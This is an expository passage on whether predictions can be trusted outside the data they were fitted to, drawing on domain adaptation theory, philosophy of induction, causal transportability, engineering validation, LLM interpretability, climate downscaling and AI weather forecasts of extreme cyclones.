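ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The source error, ε_S(h), is the rule's error rate in Budapest, which a held-out test can estimate.

The divergence, *d*, measures the differences between the two hospitals' input distributions that are detectable using the rules in *H*. Any two rules in *H* disagree on some fraction of patients in Budapest and some fraction in Long Beach. The largest gap between those fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½*d*. The analyst can estimate *d* without any diagnoses by mixing the two groups of patients and training a classifier to guess which hospital each patient came from. The worse the classifier does,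 the smaller the divergence.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule in *H* achieves in the two places:

λ = min [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)], taken over all rules h′ in H.

If a rule exists that errs on 5 percent of patients in each hospital, λ is at most 10 percent.

To prove the bound, let *h\** be the rule that achieves this minimum. In Long Beach, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½*d* more often than in Budapest, and in Budapest they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½*d* gives the bound.

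Suppose the source error is 10 percent and ½*d* is 8 percent. If λ is 10 percent, the target error is at most 28 percent. If λ is 70 percent, the limit is 88 percent, which is nearly useless. The Budapest records and the Long Beach ages and cholesterol levels could be the same in both cases. One of the two error rates added together in λ is for Long Beach, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the true diagnoses there. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, find a similar term in most of the later bounds they list, and note that quantifying it usually requires at least some target outcomes. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*, likewise call it impossible to estimate the best target rule without target outcomes. Assuming that λ is small therefore means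 assuming that the pattern continues, in the sense that some rule in the class works in both places.

The measurable part has its own difficulties. An estimate of the divergence from *m* patients per hospital needs an allowance for sampling error of

4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where *v* measures the complexity of the class and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For straight-line rules with two inputs, *v* is 3. At 95 percent confidence, the allowance is 89 percentage points with 1,000 patients per hospital and still 11 points with 100,000.

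Strict extrapolation makes the bound useless even with unlimited data. Suppose that all the Budapest patients are under 60, all the Long Beach patients are over 60, and each rule in the class predicts disease above some cut-off age. Cut-offs of 60 and 120 give the same prediction for every patient in Budapest and opposite predictions for every patient in Long Beach. Then ½*d* is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100 percent. A richer class of rules makes a small λ easier to achieve, but it also allows more disagreement between rules about the new patients.

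### Why covariate shift is not enough

Many methods for domain adaptation assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels does not. This resembles the continuation assumption. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even under covariate shift, a small λ alone or a small divergence alone gives no guarantee. In both cases, for every learning method and every sample size, there is a target on which the method has at least an even chance of an error rate of 50 percent or more.

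The example with the two age groups shows why a small λ is not enough. If none of the Budapest patients has heart disease, cut-offs of 60 and 120 both fit perfectly. Suppose one of them is the true rule for both hospitals. Then covariate shift holds and λ is zero. But either everyone in Long Beach is ill or nobody is, and the Budapest data can't show which.

To show that a small divergence is not enough, the proof alternates source and target points along a line. For example, a surveyor might visit only the odd-numbered houses on a street of 2,000 and find that none of their cellars flood. The class contains rules of the form "every house up to number *t* floods". Any two of these rules disagree only about a run of consecutively numbered houses, which contains almost equal shares of the odd and even numbers, so ½*d* is only 0.001. Covariate shift also holds, because whether a given house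 floods doesn't depend on who visits it. Yet the even-numbered houses, on the other side of the street, may all flood. Each prediction about one of them that is right if they all flood is wrong if none do, so the error rates of any set of predictions in the two cases add up to 100 percent.

A small λ means that some rule in the class works for both the old and the new cases. A small divergence means that rules that agree about the old cases mostly agree about the new ones. Together these conditions are sufficient, so also assuming covariate shift adds nothing.

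The covariate shift assumption helps more when the old and new inputs overlap, because the analyst can then check what happened in similar cases. But Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of those samples can be target inputs without outcomes, so such inputs are useful under those assumptions.

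Methods that adjust a model to the new inputs cannot avoid the problem. Reweighting, for example, gives more influence to old cases that resemble the new ones. The impossibility paper describes two tasks with nearly the same measurable properties. Reweighting cuts the error on new data from 100 percent to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100 percent in the other. Another approach looks for features with similar distributions in the old and new data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which such methods meet their training objective perfectly but the error on new data is arbitrarily bad. Kouw and Loog write that the user of any adaptive method has to assume some condition, so every such method fails in some setting.

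### Do the replies to Hume help?

*A Material Theory of Induction*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher John Norton, argues that particular facts, rather than a universal principle, justify each inductive inference. A few samples are enough to conclude that all bismuth melts at 271 °C, but the same number of wax samples would not justify a similar conclusion about wax. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is better because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures.

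People learned that fact about elements from experience too, so Hume's question returns. Norton answers that the fact rests on other particular facts, not on a universal principle. Philosophers dispute whether this solves Hume's problem, but validation doesn't require settling that dispute. A doctor who wonders whether a rule from Budapest will work in Long Beach doesn't also doubt chemistry. Norton's theory explains how there can be good reasons for an extrapolation before the outcomes are known, though not how there could be proof. It is still difficult to establish that the supporting fact holds in conditions nobody has observed, a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle.

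Gerhard Schurz, another philosopher, takes a different route in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). Schurz accepts that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but argues that a strategy called meta-induction is the best available whatever the world is like. A meta-inductivist watches several forecasting methods and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. A known theorem limits the resulting "regret", which is how much larger the meta-inductivist's total error is than that of the best single method. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and grow suitably with the size of the miss, a standard version with *K* methods and *n* rounds has a total regret of at most

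√(½ n log K).

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 34, or 0.034 per round. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, whether or not the future resembles the past.

This result is real, but it does not show that a pattern will continue. The meta-inductivist does well only if at least one of the methods does. If all ten fail in a pandemic, so does the combination. The strategy also needs to learn the outcome after each round. For a single forecast, the formula gives a limit of about 1.07, which is more than the largest possible error. Meta-induction would not have helped Columbia's engineers, who had one case and no feedback. Users of Flu Trends could have compared Google's estimates with a simpler forecast each week and shifted their trust as the official figures came in, but this would have protected them only after errors had appeared. Wolpert adds that the guarantees are weak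 for science as people practise it, because scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply to the no-free-lunch theorems rather than to Hume directly. The theorems treat a learning method as making predictions from data alone, but many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, meaning a set of candidate rules. We can then ask whether the method does as well as possible *relative to that model*. Learning theory can prove that cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation by this standard.

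Their reply explains why some methods deserve more trust than others even though no method works in every world. It doesn't show that the user has supplied the right model, so the user has to defend that choice separately. A statistician who chooses a logistic curve for the O-rings can have excellent reasons for the fitting method and still have no reason to believe that the curve holds at 31 °F.

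### What remains possible

These results show that, without assumptions, no test on existing data can prove that a pattern will continue, even if the inputs expected in the new conditions are known. More computing power or a better learning method would not help, because the proofs cover every procedure. Guarantees for modern AI models also depend on assumptions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that a guarantee of robustness may assume a kind of disturbance that natural shifts need not match.

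Evidence from outside the data that the model was fitted to can still support an assumption, so the results don't show that all assumptions are equally good. Before the next flood, the surveyor on the half-visited street could find out whether the cellars on both sides are equally deep and drain into the same sewer. If so, the dry cellars on one side are a good reason to expect dry cellars on the other. If the even-numbered cellars are two metres deeper, the surveyor knows not to rely on the extrapolation.

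## Can knowledge of how a system works justify an extrapolation?

Knowing what produces a pattern justifies expecting it to continue only if the same causes operate in the new conditions. Finding out whether they do may take as much knowledge as the extrapolation was meant to supply.

### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists test suspect chemicals on rats because it would be wrong to test them on people. Suppose a rat's body turns a chemical X into a by-product Z, and Z causes tumours, Y. The result carries over to humans if the same chain, X → Z → Y, operates in them. Toxicologists could check this by showing that X leads to Z in humans and that Z leads to tumours. But that would already show that X causes cancer in humans, so the rat study would be unnecessary.

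*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) uses a chain of this form to explain what philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised the problem in the 1990s, and Daniel Steel examined it at book length in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To escape the circle, an extrapolator needs partial knowledge of the target that answers the question only when combined with fuller knowledge of the case already studied.

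A simpler policy is to assume that two cases are alike unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they know of few differences between the cases.

### Rats, mice and humans

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Late stages are the most informative, because an early difference matters only if it changes something later. Suppose every effect of the chemical has to pass through one late stage, a bottleneck. If exposure affects that stage in humans as it does in rats, no earlier difference has blocked the effect.

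Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould on food, which causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Exposed people had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the disease. So researchers wanted to know whether humans resemble rats or mice. All three species convert the poison into the same by-product, which mice then detoxify very effectively but rats and humans do not. In rats the by-product binds to DNA in the liver and causes a characteristic mutation, and researchers found the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat is the better model for humans.

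Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that the circle remains. Each comparison needed a study of human material, and they argue that such a study makes the rodent study redundant. This goes too far, because neither body of evidence was enough alone. The human cells showed how the poison damages DNA, but not that the damage leads to tumours in a living body. The rats did show the whole process, from poison to tumour, but couldn't establish that it operates in people.

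Their objection to bottlenecks is harder to answer. Researchers may pick the wrong bottleneck, or miss a route that bypasses it. Doctors once gave antiarrhythmic drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppress extra heartbeats, which seemed to lead to sudden death. In a randomised trial, 4.5 percent of the patients on two of these drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with 1.2 percent of those on a placebo. The drugs had activated a mechanism that nobody suspected, and a researcher who checked only the extra heartbeats would have found what the theory predicted.

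Howick and colleagues accept that knowing a mechanism sometimes helps, mostly by warning against an extrapolation. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors could have foreseen the danger. Approving an extrapolation is much harder than rejecting one, because a single known and relevant difference is enough to reject it, while approval requires confidence that no unknown difference matters.

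### Interventions that nobody has tried

In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation, because the aim is to attribute an observed effect to its cause. Policy makers usually face predictive extrapolation, in which they want to know what an intervention will do somewhere it hasn't been tried. Khosrowi argues that comparative process tracing seldom helps there, at least with the statistical data economists prefer.

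Suppose that free insecticide-treated bed nets have reduced malaria in one region because people hang them over their beds. Researchers would like to compare the share of nets that people hang up there with the share in a second region, but nobody has ever handed out nets in the second region, so even the most detailed records from it contain no data on this. A trial in the second region would show whether nets reduce malaria there, but it would also make the first region's results unnecessary.

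Two nutrition programmes show how such a prediction can fail. One, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, combined food supplements with health care and education, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Children's bodies presumably use food in much the same way in both places, but in Bangladesh the food often did not add to what the children ate. The project taught mothers about nutrition, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping and, in many households, a mother-in-law ran the kitchen.

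Khosrowi suggests looking beyond statistics. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a free net. Some might say they would fish with it. Such interviews can't reveal how far malaria will fall, however many there are, so using this evidence isn't circular. But it is unreliable, because people overestimate their own diligence and may say whatever gets them a net. Even so, a few conversations about who buys and serves the food might have exposed the weak point of the Bangladesh project before it started.

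### What two populations must share

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out formal conditions for carrying a causal effect from one population to another, which they call transportability. In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured a treatment's effect in each age group, and someone wants to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, then

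P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over the age groups z.

Here do(x) means giving everyone treatment x, y is the outcome, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in people under 50 and by 30 points in older people. If 70 percent of the Los Angeles population is under 50, the average gain there is 7 + 9 = 16 points. If 40 percent of the New York population is under 50, the average gain there is 4 + 18 = 22 points.

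Now suppose that nobody recorded age, but both cities recorded language skills, which improve with age and have no effect on recovery. New Yorkers score higher. If that is because they are older, the gain in New York is still 22 points. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn these skills sooner, the gain is 16 points, as in Los Angeles. The recorded data can be the same in both cases, so the analyst can't choose between the two figures without knowing why the scores differ.

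Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra node, S, points to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. In the age example, S points to age but not to recovery. The missing arrow represents the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. A set of measured characteristics is S-admissible if, among people who share them and receive the same treatment in an experiment, outcomes have the same distribution in both cities. The formula holds for any S-admissible set of characteristics that the treatment doesn't affect. No such set exists if S points directly to recovery. If S points to every variable, the two populations need not share any mechanism, so the trial provides no evidence about the other population.

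To prove that an effect is not transportable, one has to find two causal models that fit the diagram and agree on all the available data but differ on the target. This is the earlier two-worlds argument, except that the diagram limits which worlds are allowed.

The formula can't cover a group that was missing from the trial, such as people over 80. The measured characteristic must also change the intervention's effect in the same way in both places. In Khosrowi's notation, the effect is β + γW, where *W* is the characteristic and γ is its influence on the effect. Extra tutoring might make schooling more effective where it helps pupils review their lessons (γ is positive), but less effective where classmates look down on those who need it (γ is negative). An analyst who adjusts for the amount of tutoring in the second setting but uses γ from the first would adjust in the wrong direction.

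Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram does, and that the analyst must supply it. The method therefore does not validate the continuation assumption, but it does reduce it to specific claims, such as "same age, same response", that people can dispute or investigate. Pearl and Bareinboim contrast this with researchers who "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

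### A trusted theory with weaker parts inside

Engineers are often in a better position to justify an extrapolation than policy makers, because part of their model is a physical law that nobody doubts. A simulation of a bridge uses Newton's laws, but it also needs a formula for how the steel stretches, which comes from tests on samples. Oliver and colleagues call the combination a composite model and the less reliable formulas embedded models. *Validating the Prediction of Unobserved Quantities* (Moser, Terejanu and colleagues, 2012), an earlier report by the same four researchers, states the principle behind their approach, which is to extrapolate the trusted theory but use each embedded model only where it has been tested.

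The difficulty is how to allow for errors in the embedded models. A common method, due to Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, adds an error term to the model's output:

observed quantity = model output + δ.

The analyst fits the error term δ to the gaps between the model's output and the measurements. This can work well for the quantity that was measured. But if the measurements are positions and the decision depends on a maximum speed, the speed needs its own error term, and there are no measured speeds to fit or test it with. We cannot work out the error in the model's speed from knowing that it puts a position 2 centimetres too high. The fitted δ is a statistical description of past gaps, so there is no reason to expect it to hold under new conditions.

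Oliver and colleagues put the error term where the error arises. If the doubtful part of the model is a force, they replace that force with

force = embedded model + ε,

and let the trusted equations work out what ε does to every output. Position and speed both depend on the same uncertain force, so measurements of position now limit the uncertainty about speed.

The procedure then has three stages. In calibration, the analyst fits the unknown constants, including those that describe ε, to data. In validation, the analyst checks that every measurement is a plausible result of the model with its stated uncertainties. Passing means only that the data have not yet refuted the model. In predictive assessment, the analyst examines the prediction itself. If it depends heavily on some constant, the data must have constrained that constant tightly, unless the constant is as well established as the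 speed of light. The analyst must also check that each embedded model stays within its domain of applicability, the range of conditions in which there is reason to trust it.

### One set of measurements, three verdicts

The procedure's authors demonstrate it on a weight attached to a spring and a damper, a device that slows motion as a shock absorber does. Newton's second law is the trusted theory. The embedded models are a spring force proportional to the displacement *x* and a damping force proportional to the speed:

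mẍ + cẋ + kx = 0.

Here *m* is the mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *c* the strength of the damping, while ẋ and ẍ are speed and acceleration. The weight starts at rest at *x* = 4. The modeller has slightly noisy measurements of its position at eight later moments in each of two runs, one with a mass of 1 and one with a mass of 2, and has to predict the maximum speed for a mass of 5. The "real" system is a simulation whose equations the modeller does not know. In it, the damper fluid warms up as it works, weakening the damping.

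Whether the prediction is justified depends on what else the modeller knows:

| Knowledge of the damper | Treatment of *c* | Fit to the measurements | Extrapolate to mass 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known flaw | One fixed unknown value | Fails at mass 1 | No |
| Flawed, cause unknown | A spread of values | Good at both masses | No |
| Flawed because it warms up | The same spread of values | Good at both masses | Yes |

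In the first case, the best fit has *k* near 2.95 and *c* near 0.8. The errors are small, but much larger than measurement noise can explain. The researchers score each measurement from 0 to 1 for how typical it is of the model's predictions, and treat a score below about 0.05 or 0.01 as implausible. Three of the measurements used to fit the model score about one millionth or less. The model is missing something, and the modeller can't tell how much it will matter at mass 5.

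In the other two cases, the modeller lets *c* vary and fits the amount of variation to the data. Every measurement now scores about 0.4 or more. But a modeller who doesn't know why the damping varies has no reason to think it will vary by the same amount, or less, with a heavier weight.

Someone who has noticed that the damper gets warm has a reason to extrapolate. A heavier weight moves and loses energy more slowly, so the fluid should heat up less and *c* should vary less. The spread fitted at mass 1 should therefore be wider than necessary at mass 5, making the prediction cautious. This reasoning can be partly tested. When the researchers fitted the model to the mass-2 data alone, the spread in *c* fell by nearly 44 percent, from 0.041 to 0.023. They accepted the extrapolation, and the true maximum speed was well within the predicted range.

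The second and third modellers have the same measurements, equations and fit. The only difference is that one of them knows the damper gets warm, which the position data don't show. The test at mass 2 supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the spread keeps shrinking up to mass 5. The physics of heating is the reason to expect that it does.

### Extrapolating the whole but not the parts

A mass of 5 is far outside the range from 1 to 2, but the spring and the damper do not respond to mass. The spring responds to displacement, which never exceeds its starting value of 4, whatever the mass. The damper responds to speed and temperature. With the constants fitted in the first case, the equation gives a top speed of about 5 at mass 1 and only about 2.6 at mass 5, so the damper stays within the range of speeds already observed. Only Newton's law, which is well established, has to hold for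 an untested mass. In the same way, an engineer can predict how a building of a new design will behave under a new load, provided that the steel at each point stretches no further than samples did in tests.

Trusted laws around a component don't correct it outside its own range. For example, some researchers use neural networks inside climate models to estimate the effects of clouds and storms too small for the model to represent. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such network worked in climates 1 to 2 °C warmer than the one it had learned from, but made large errors at 4 °C. The errors remained even when researchers forced a network to obey the conservation laws exactly.

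Beucler and colleagues used physics to bring a network's inputs back into the range of its training data. Saturated air near sea level holds about 14.5 grams of water vapour per kilogram at 20 °C and about 18.5 grams at 24 °C. The training data for a network trained at 20 °C therefore contains no air with 17 grams. But at 24 °C that air has a relative humidity of about 92 percent, which is within the training range. They replaced the amount of vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with a measure of how strongly warm air rises. They chose these inputs by how well a network trained in a cold climate worked in the present one, then tested them in a climate 8 °C warmer than the training climate. Networks with the new inputs stayed accurate across several climates in three atmospheric models, though all of these climates were simulated.

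Even if the inputs stay in range, the extrapolation could fail because the link between relative humidity and storms could change with warming. Physics gives some reason to think that it mostly doesn't, but each process needs its own justification. *CERA* (2025), a later project on the same problem, leaves radiative heating out of its network because it isn't clear in advance that inputs suited to moist air would also suit radiation.

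Oliver and colleagues admit that their procedure cannot deal with "unknown unknowns". Suppose the spring's support begins to bend under any mass above 3. The measurements at 1 and 2 would show no sign of it, every check would succeed, and the prediction for 5 would be wrong. The procedure takes the trusted knowledge as given, so it may not detect a mistake in that knowledge either. Moser and colleagues discuss an older argument, by Naomi Oreskes and others, that nobody can validate a numerical model of a natural system. They agree that nobody can prove such a model true, and expect that it will generally be impossible to show beyond doubt even that the model is adequate for a stated purpose.

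### Models with no trusted theory inside

A large language model has no equivalent of Newton's law. Anyone who has the model can follow every step of its arithmetic and compute its answer to a new question, but this doesn't show whether the answer will be right. For that, researchers would need a simpler account of what the model is doing and reasons to think it will do the same on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for such accounts.

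Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, finds that the field has no coherent theory of when a mechanism found in one model will exist in another. Trott examined a simple mechanism in small language models of four sizes. Attention heads are components that control which earlier words a model draws on, and Trott studied those that draw mainly on the word just before. In every size, these heads appeared after about 1,000 steps of training, but their location in the network varied. A researcher could therefore predict fairly well when such a head will form in another model of this family, but not where.

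Mechanisms can differ within a single model too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* (2026) studied circuits, the sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. It varied surface details of each task, such as the number of people in a sentence, while keeping the underlying rule the same, and tested whether the circuit found on one version also explained the model's behaviour on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, this held in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. A mechanism that researchers have confirmed on familiar questions may therefore not be the one the model uses when the wording changes.

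*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) offers more encouraging evidence. It uses known mechanisms to predict which of a model's answers will be correct under altered conditions. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits, which it does by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results. The researchers changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which made the model less accurate. For each new question, they copied the internal result of the comparison into the model's processing of old questions that it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the new question, it had probably used the same method on both. Across five tasks, this test was nearly 14 percent better than earlier methods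 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, on the usual measure.

This method resembles comparative process tracing because the researchers compare one intermediate stage and don't need the correct answers to the new questions. It works only for tasks whose mechanism is already at least partly known. It gives a better guess about each answer but doesn't set a limit on the error, and it assumes that the correct rule for the task stays the same.

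That last assumption matters most when a model predicts events in the world. Google's developers knew exactly how Flu Trends turned searches into estimates, but studying its workings could not have revealed that people would search differently during the pandemic. Extrapolation by a network inside a climate model is easier to defend, because physics describes both the air and the model. For a network that predicts what people will do, justifying an extrapolation would require knowledge of people, and no theory of human behaviour is as reliable as Newton's laws.

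## Can an extrapolation be tested on held-back or simulated data?

An analyst who has no data from the new conditions can still test a similar extrapolation on existing data. They hold back the far end of the data, such as the latest years, the largest sizes or the most extreme events. They then fit the model to the rest and predict the part they held back.

A random held-out sample doesn't test extrapolation, because some of the most extreme cases will end up in each part of the data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) makes this point about a model that generates artificial rainstorms. To find out whether the model could produce storms more extreme than those it learned from, the researchers had to withhold such storms deliberately.

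### Leaving out the coldest flights

The O-ring records from before the Challenger disaster show how the method works. On the 19 flights at 66 °F or warmer, damage was rare and no more common on the cooler of those flights. A logistic curve fitted to these 19 flights alone is therefore almost flat. It predicts fewer than one damaged O-ring among the 24 on the four coldest flights, but five were damaged.

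The warm flights hardly constrain the slope of the logistic curve. A standard 95 percent interval for the damage rate at 58 °F runs from about 0.1 to 40 percent. The failure therefore doesn't refute the curve, but it does show that the best estimate from the warm flights was unreliable for flights 3 to 13 degrees colder. A random held-out sample would probably have missed this, since some cold flights would have stayed in the data used for fitting.

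If the prediction had succeeded, the analyst would have known that the curve fitted above 66 °F held down to 53 °F. To rely on the curve at Challenger's 31 °F, the analyst would still have had to make the continuation assumption, this time for temperatures below 53 °F. For example, a growth curve fitted to bacteria in a flask can correctly predict each new hour of growth until the food runs short.

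Passing a held-back test is still some evidence for a model, because it rules out every rival that predicts a break within the held-back range. Passing over a longer range is stronger evidence, since the model had more chances to fail. But a longer range leaves less data for fitting, so the analyst has to compromise on its length. One solution is to repeat the test with several cut-offs and see how quickly the error grows with distance from the fitted data.

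Two habits weaken the test. If an analyst tries 20 models and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back end, that end has become part of the fitting data. Analysts also usually refit the model to all the data before using it, so the model they use is not quite the one they tested.

### A simulated future in place of the real one

Climate researchers can test a much longer step. Global climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are typically 100 to 300 km wide, which is too coarse for planning a city's defences against heat. Statistical downscaling adds local detail by fitting a rule that links a global model's output for past decades to local observations, then applying that rule to the model's output for the future. The continuation assumption here, which climate researchers call the stationarity assumption, is that the rule will still hold in a warmer climate.

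An extrapolation to the 2090s can't yet be checked against observations. *The Stationarity Assumption in Statistical Downscaling*, a web page from the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), describes a substitute called the "perfect model" design. "Perfect" means only that the researchers treat the model's output as the truth, not that the model is free of errors.

The laboratory's researchers took a detailed climate simulation, with cells 25 km wide, and used it in place of observations. They then blurred the same simulation to cells of about 200 km and used that in place of a global model. The downscaling method had to recover the lost detail. The researchers fitted it to simulated daily maximum temperatures in the United States for 1979–2008 and scored it on 2086–2095, for which the simulation supplied every answer. They ran two versions of the future, both with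 high greenhouse gas emissions:

| | 1979–2008 | Less warm future | Warmer future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warming over land | – | 5.0 °C | 7.2 °C |
| Average detail lost by blurring | 1.51 °C | 1.50 °C | 1.47 °C |
| Increase in downscaling error | – | 18.5% | 38.6% |

The blurring removed about the same amount of detail in all three cases, so the task had not become harder. The errors grew because the rule fitted the new climate less well. Downscaling still improved on the blurred data on average, and over much of the central United States its error rose by less than 10 percent.

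Errors on the coasts and in summer were much larger than the national averages. In the warmer future, the average error at a point near Miami was 7.3 °C, and errors along that stretch of coast were more than five times as large as in the past. Iowa warmed by about 3 °C more than south-eastern Florida, yet its errors rose by less than 15 percent. So the amount of warming alone doesn't show where the method will fail.

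Part of the explanation is that coastal inputs leave their observed range sooner. A blurred cell on the coast mixes land air with sea air, whose temperature varies little, so the training data for that cell cover a narrow range and modest warming is enough to exceed it. The timing of the errors also fits this explanation. The method fits a separate rule for each month, and its errors were largest at the warm end of spring and autumn months, such as late April and early November, when days were most likely to be hotter than anything in that month's training data.

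Dixon and Lanzante (2018), in *Evaluating the performance of statistical downscaling and bias correction methods*, examined several methods and concluded that typical tests on historical data would be unlikely to predict when and where a method will make large errors in the future. Baek, Ullrich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating downscaled products with expected hydroclimatic co-variances*, found a similar problem in two statistical methods chosen for the Fifth US National Climate Assessment. Global climate models and detailed regional simulations both predict that rain along cold fronts will become heavier. The two statistical methods weakened this increase, although both generally reproduced the link between temperature and rain from rising warm air, in both the past and the future.

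### How real must the stand-in be?

A perfect model experiment shows how a method would perform if the real climate changed as the simulated one does. If the simulation misrepresents sea breezes, for example, a method could pass the test and still fail on a real coast. The experiment also deliberately leaves out the global model's own biases. Downscaling assumes that these biases will stay the same, but the experiment doesn't test that assumption because the blurred data come from the "true" simulation itself.

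For this reason a failure is more informative than a success. The perfect model experiment gives a detailed version of the earlier two-worlds argument. It describes a world that obeys known physics as well as the simulation does, but where the method fails near Miami. Anyone who wants to use the method there has to explain why the real Miami will be different. A method that passes has done so in only one such world, though researchers can repeat the test with other simulations.

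Some problems have a known exact answer, so a model's extrapolation can be checked without asking whether simulated data are realistic. In *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used heat flow along a rod, for which a formula gives the temperature at every point and time. They trained two kinds of neural network on a middle stretch of time. Both were accurate within that stretch, but their errors rose substantially when predicting backwards towards the start. Heat flow smooths out temperature differences, so small errors fade when a model predicts forwards and grow when it predicts backwards.

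To do better, the researchers extended the range one small step at a time. At each step they compared the prediction with the exact answer from the formula, adjusted the method's settings until the two agreed, and added the prediction to the training data. This worked well, but only because they could use the formula to correct each step. Where no exact answers are available, they propose continuing the trend in the settings, but that would be another extrapolation and would need its own justification.

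An exact benchmark can also show why an extrapolation works. In *Physical extrapolation of quantum observables by generalization with Gaussian Processes*, Vargas-Hernández and Krems (2019) trained models on one phase of a quantum system and predicted its behaviour in another, which they could check against known calculations. A magnet loses its magnetization abruptly at a critical temperature, and a smooth curve can't follow such a change. The researchers therefore extrapolated the free energy, which depends on temperature through a formula as simple as a + b/T + c/T³, and calculated the magnetization from it. Their success supports extrapolating quantities that vary smoothly across a transition, but it provides little evidence about systems in which nobody knows of such a quantity.

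### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models learn to forecast from decades of past weather data, mostly without using equations of physics. They now beat the best physics-based models on many average scores. Those scores don't measure whether the models can forecast an event more extreme than any in their training data. Researchers have tested this by removing the most extreme events from that data.

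Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained an AI model called FourCastNet on weather records from 1979 to 2015. Strong tropical cyclones have low air pressure at sea level, so the researchers removed every record with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly every cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the strongest categories. As a control, they made a second set of the same size by removing other records at random and keeping all the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of the model on each set and five more on the full data, then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

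The copies trained on the full data and on the control set forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, though the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the copies trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the reduced data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in their forecasts indicated a problem. They scored about as well as the other copies on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the fault.

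The control makes this an unusually clean test of extrapolation because it rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. However, the test covers only one model and one kind of event. It applies most directly to a model trained without strong cyclones, whereas the models in use were trained on many. In practice, the extrapolation that matters is from the strongest cyclones on record to stronger ones. The experiment gives good reason to doubt forecasts of such storms, and Sun and colleagues write that "the burden of proof is on anyone who claims" this kind of extrapolation.

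The researchers also trained models on data with strong cyclones removed from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin than models trained without any strong cyclones, evidently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in all the training sets but didn't help, presumably because different physical processes drive them.

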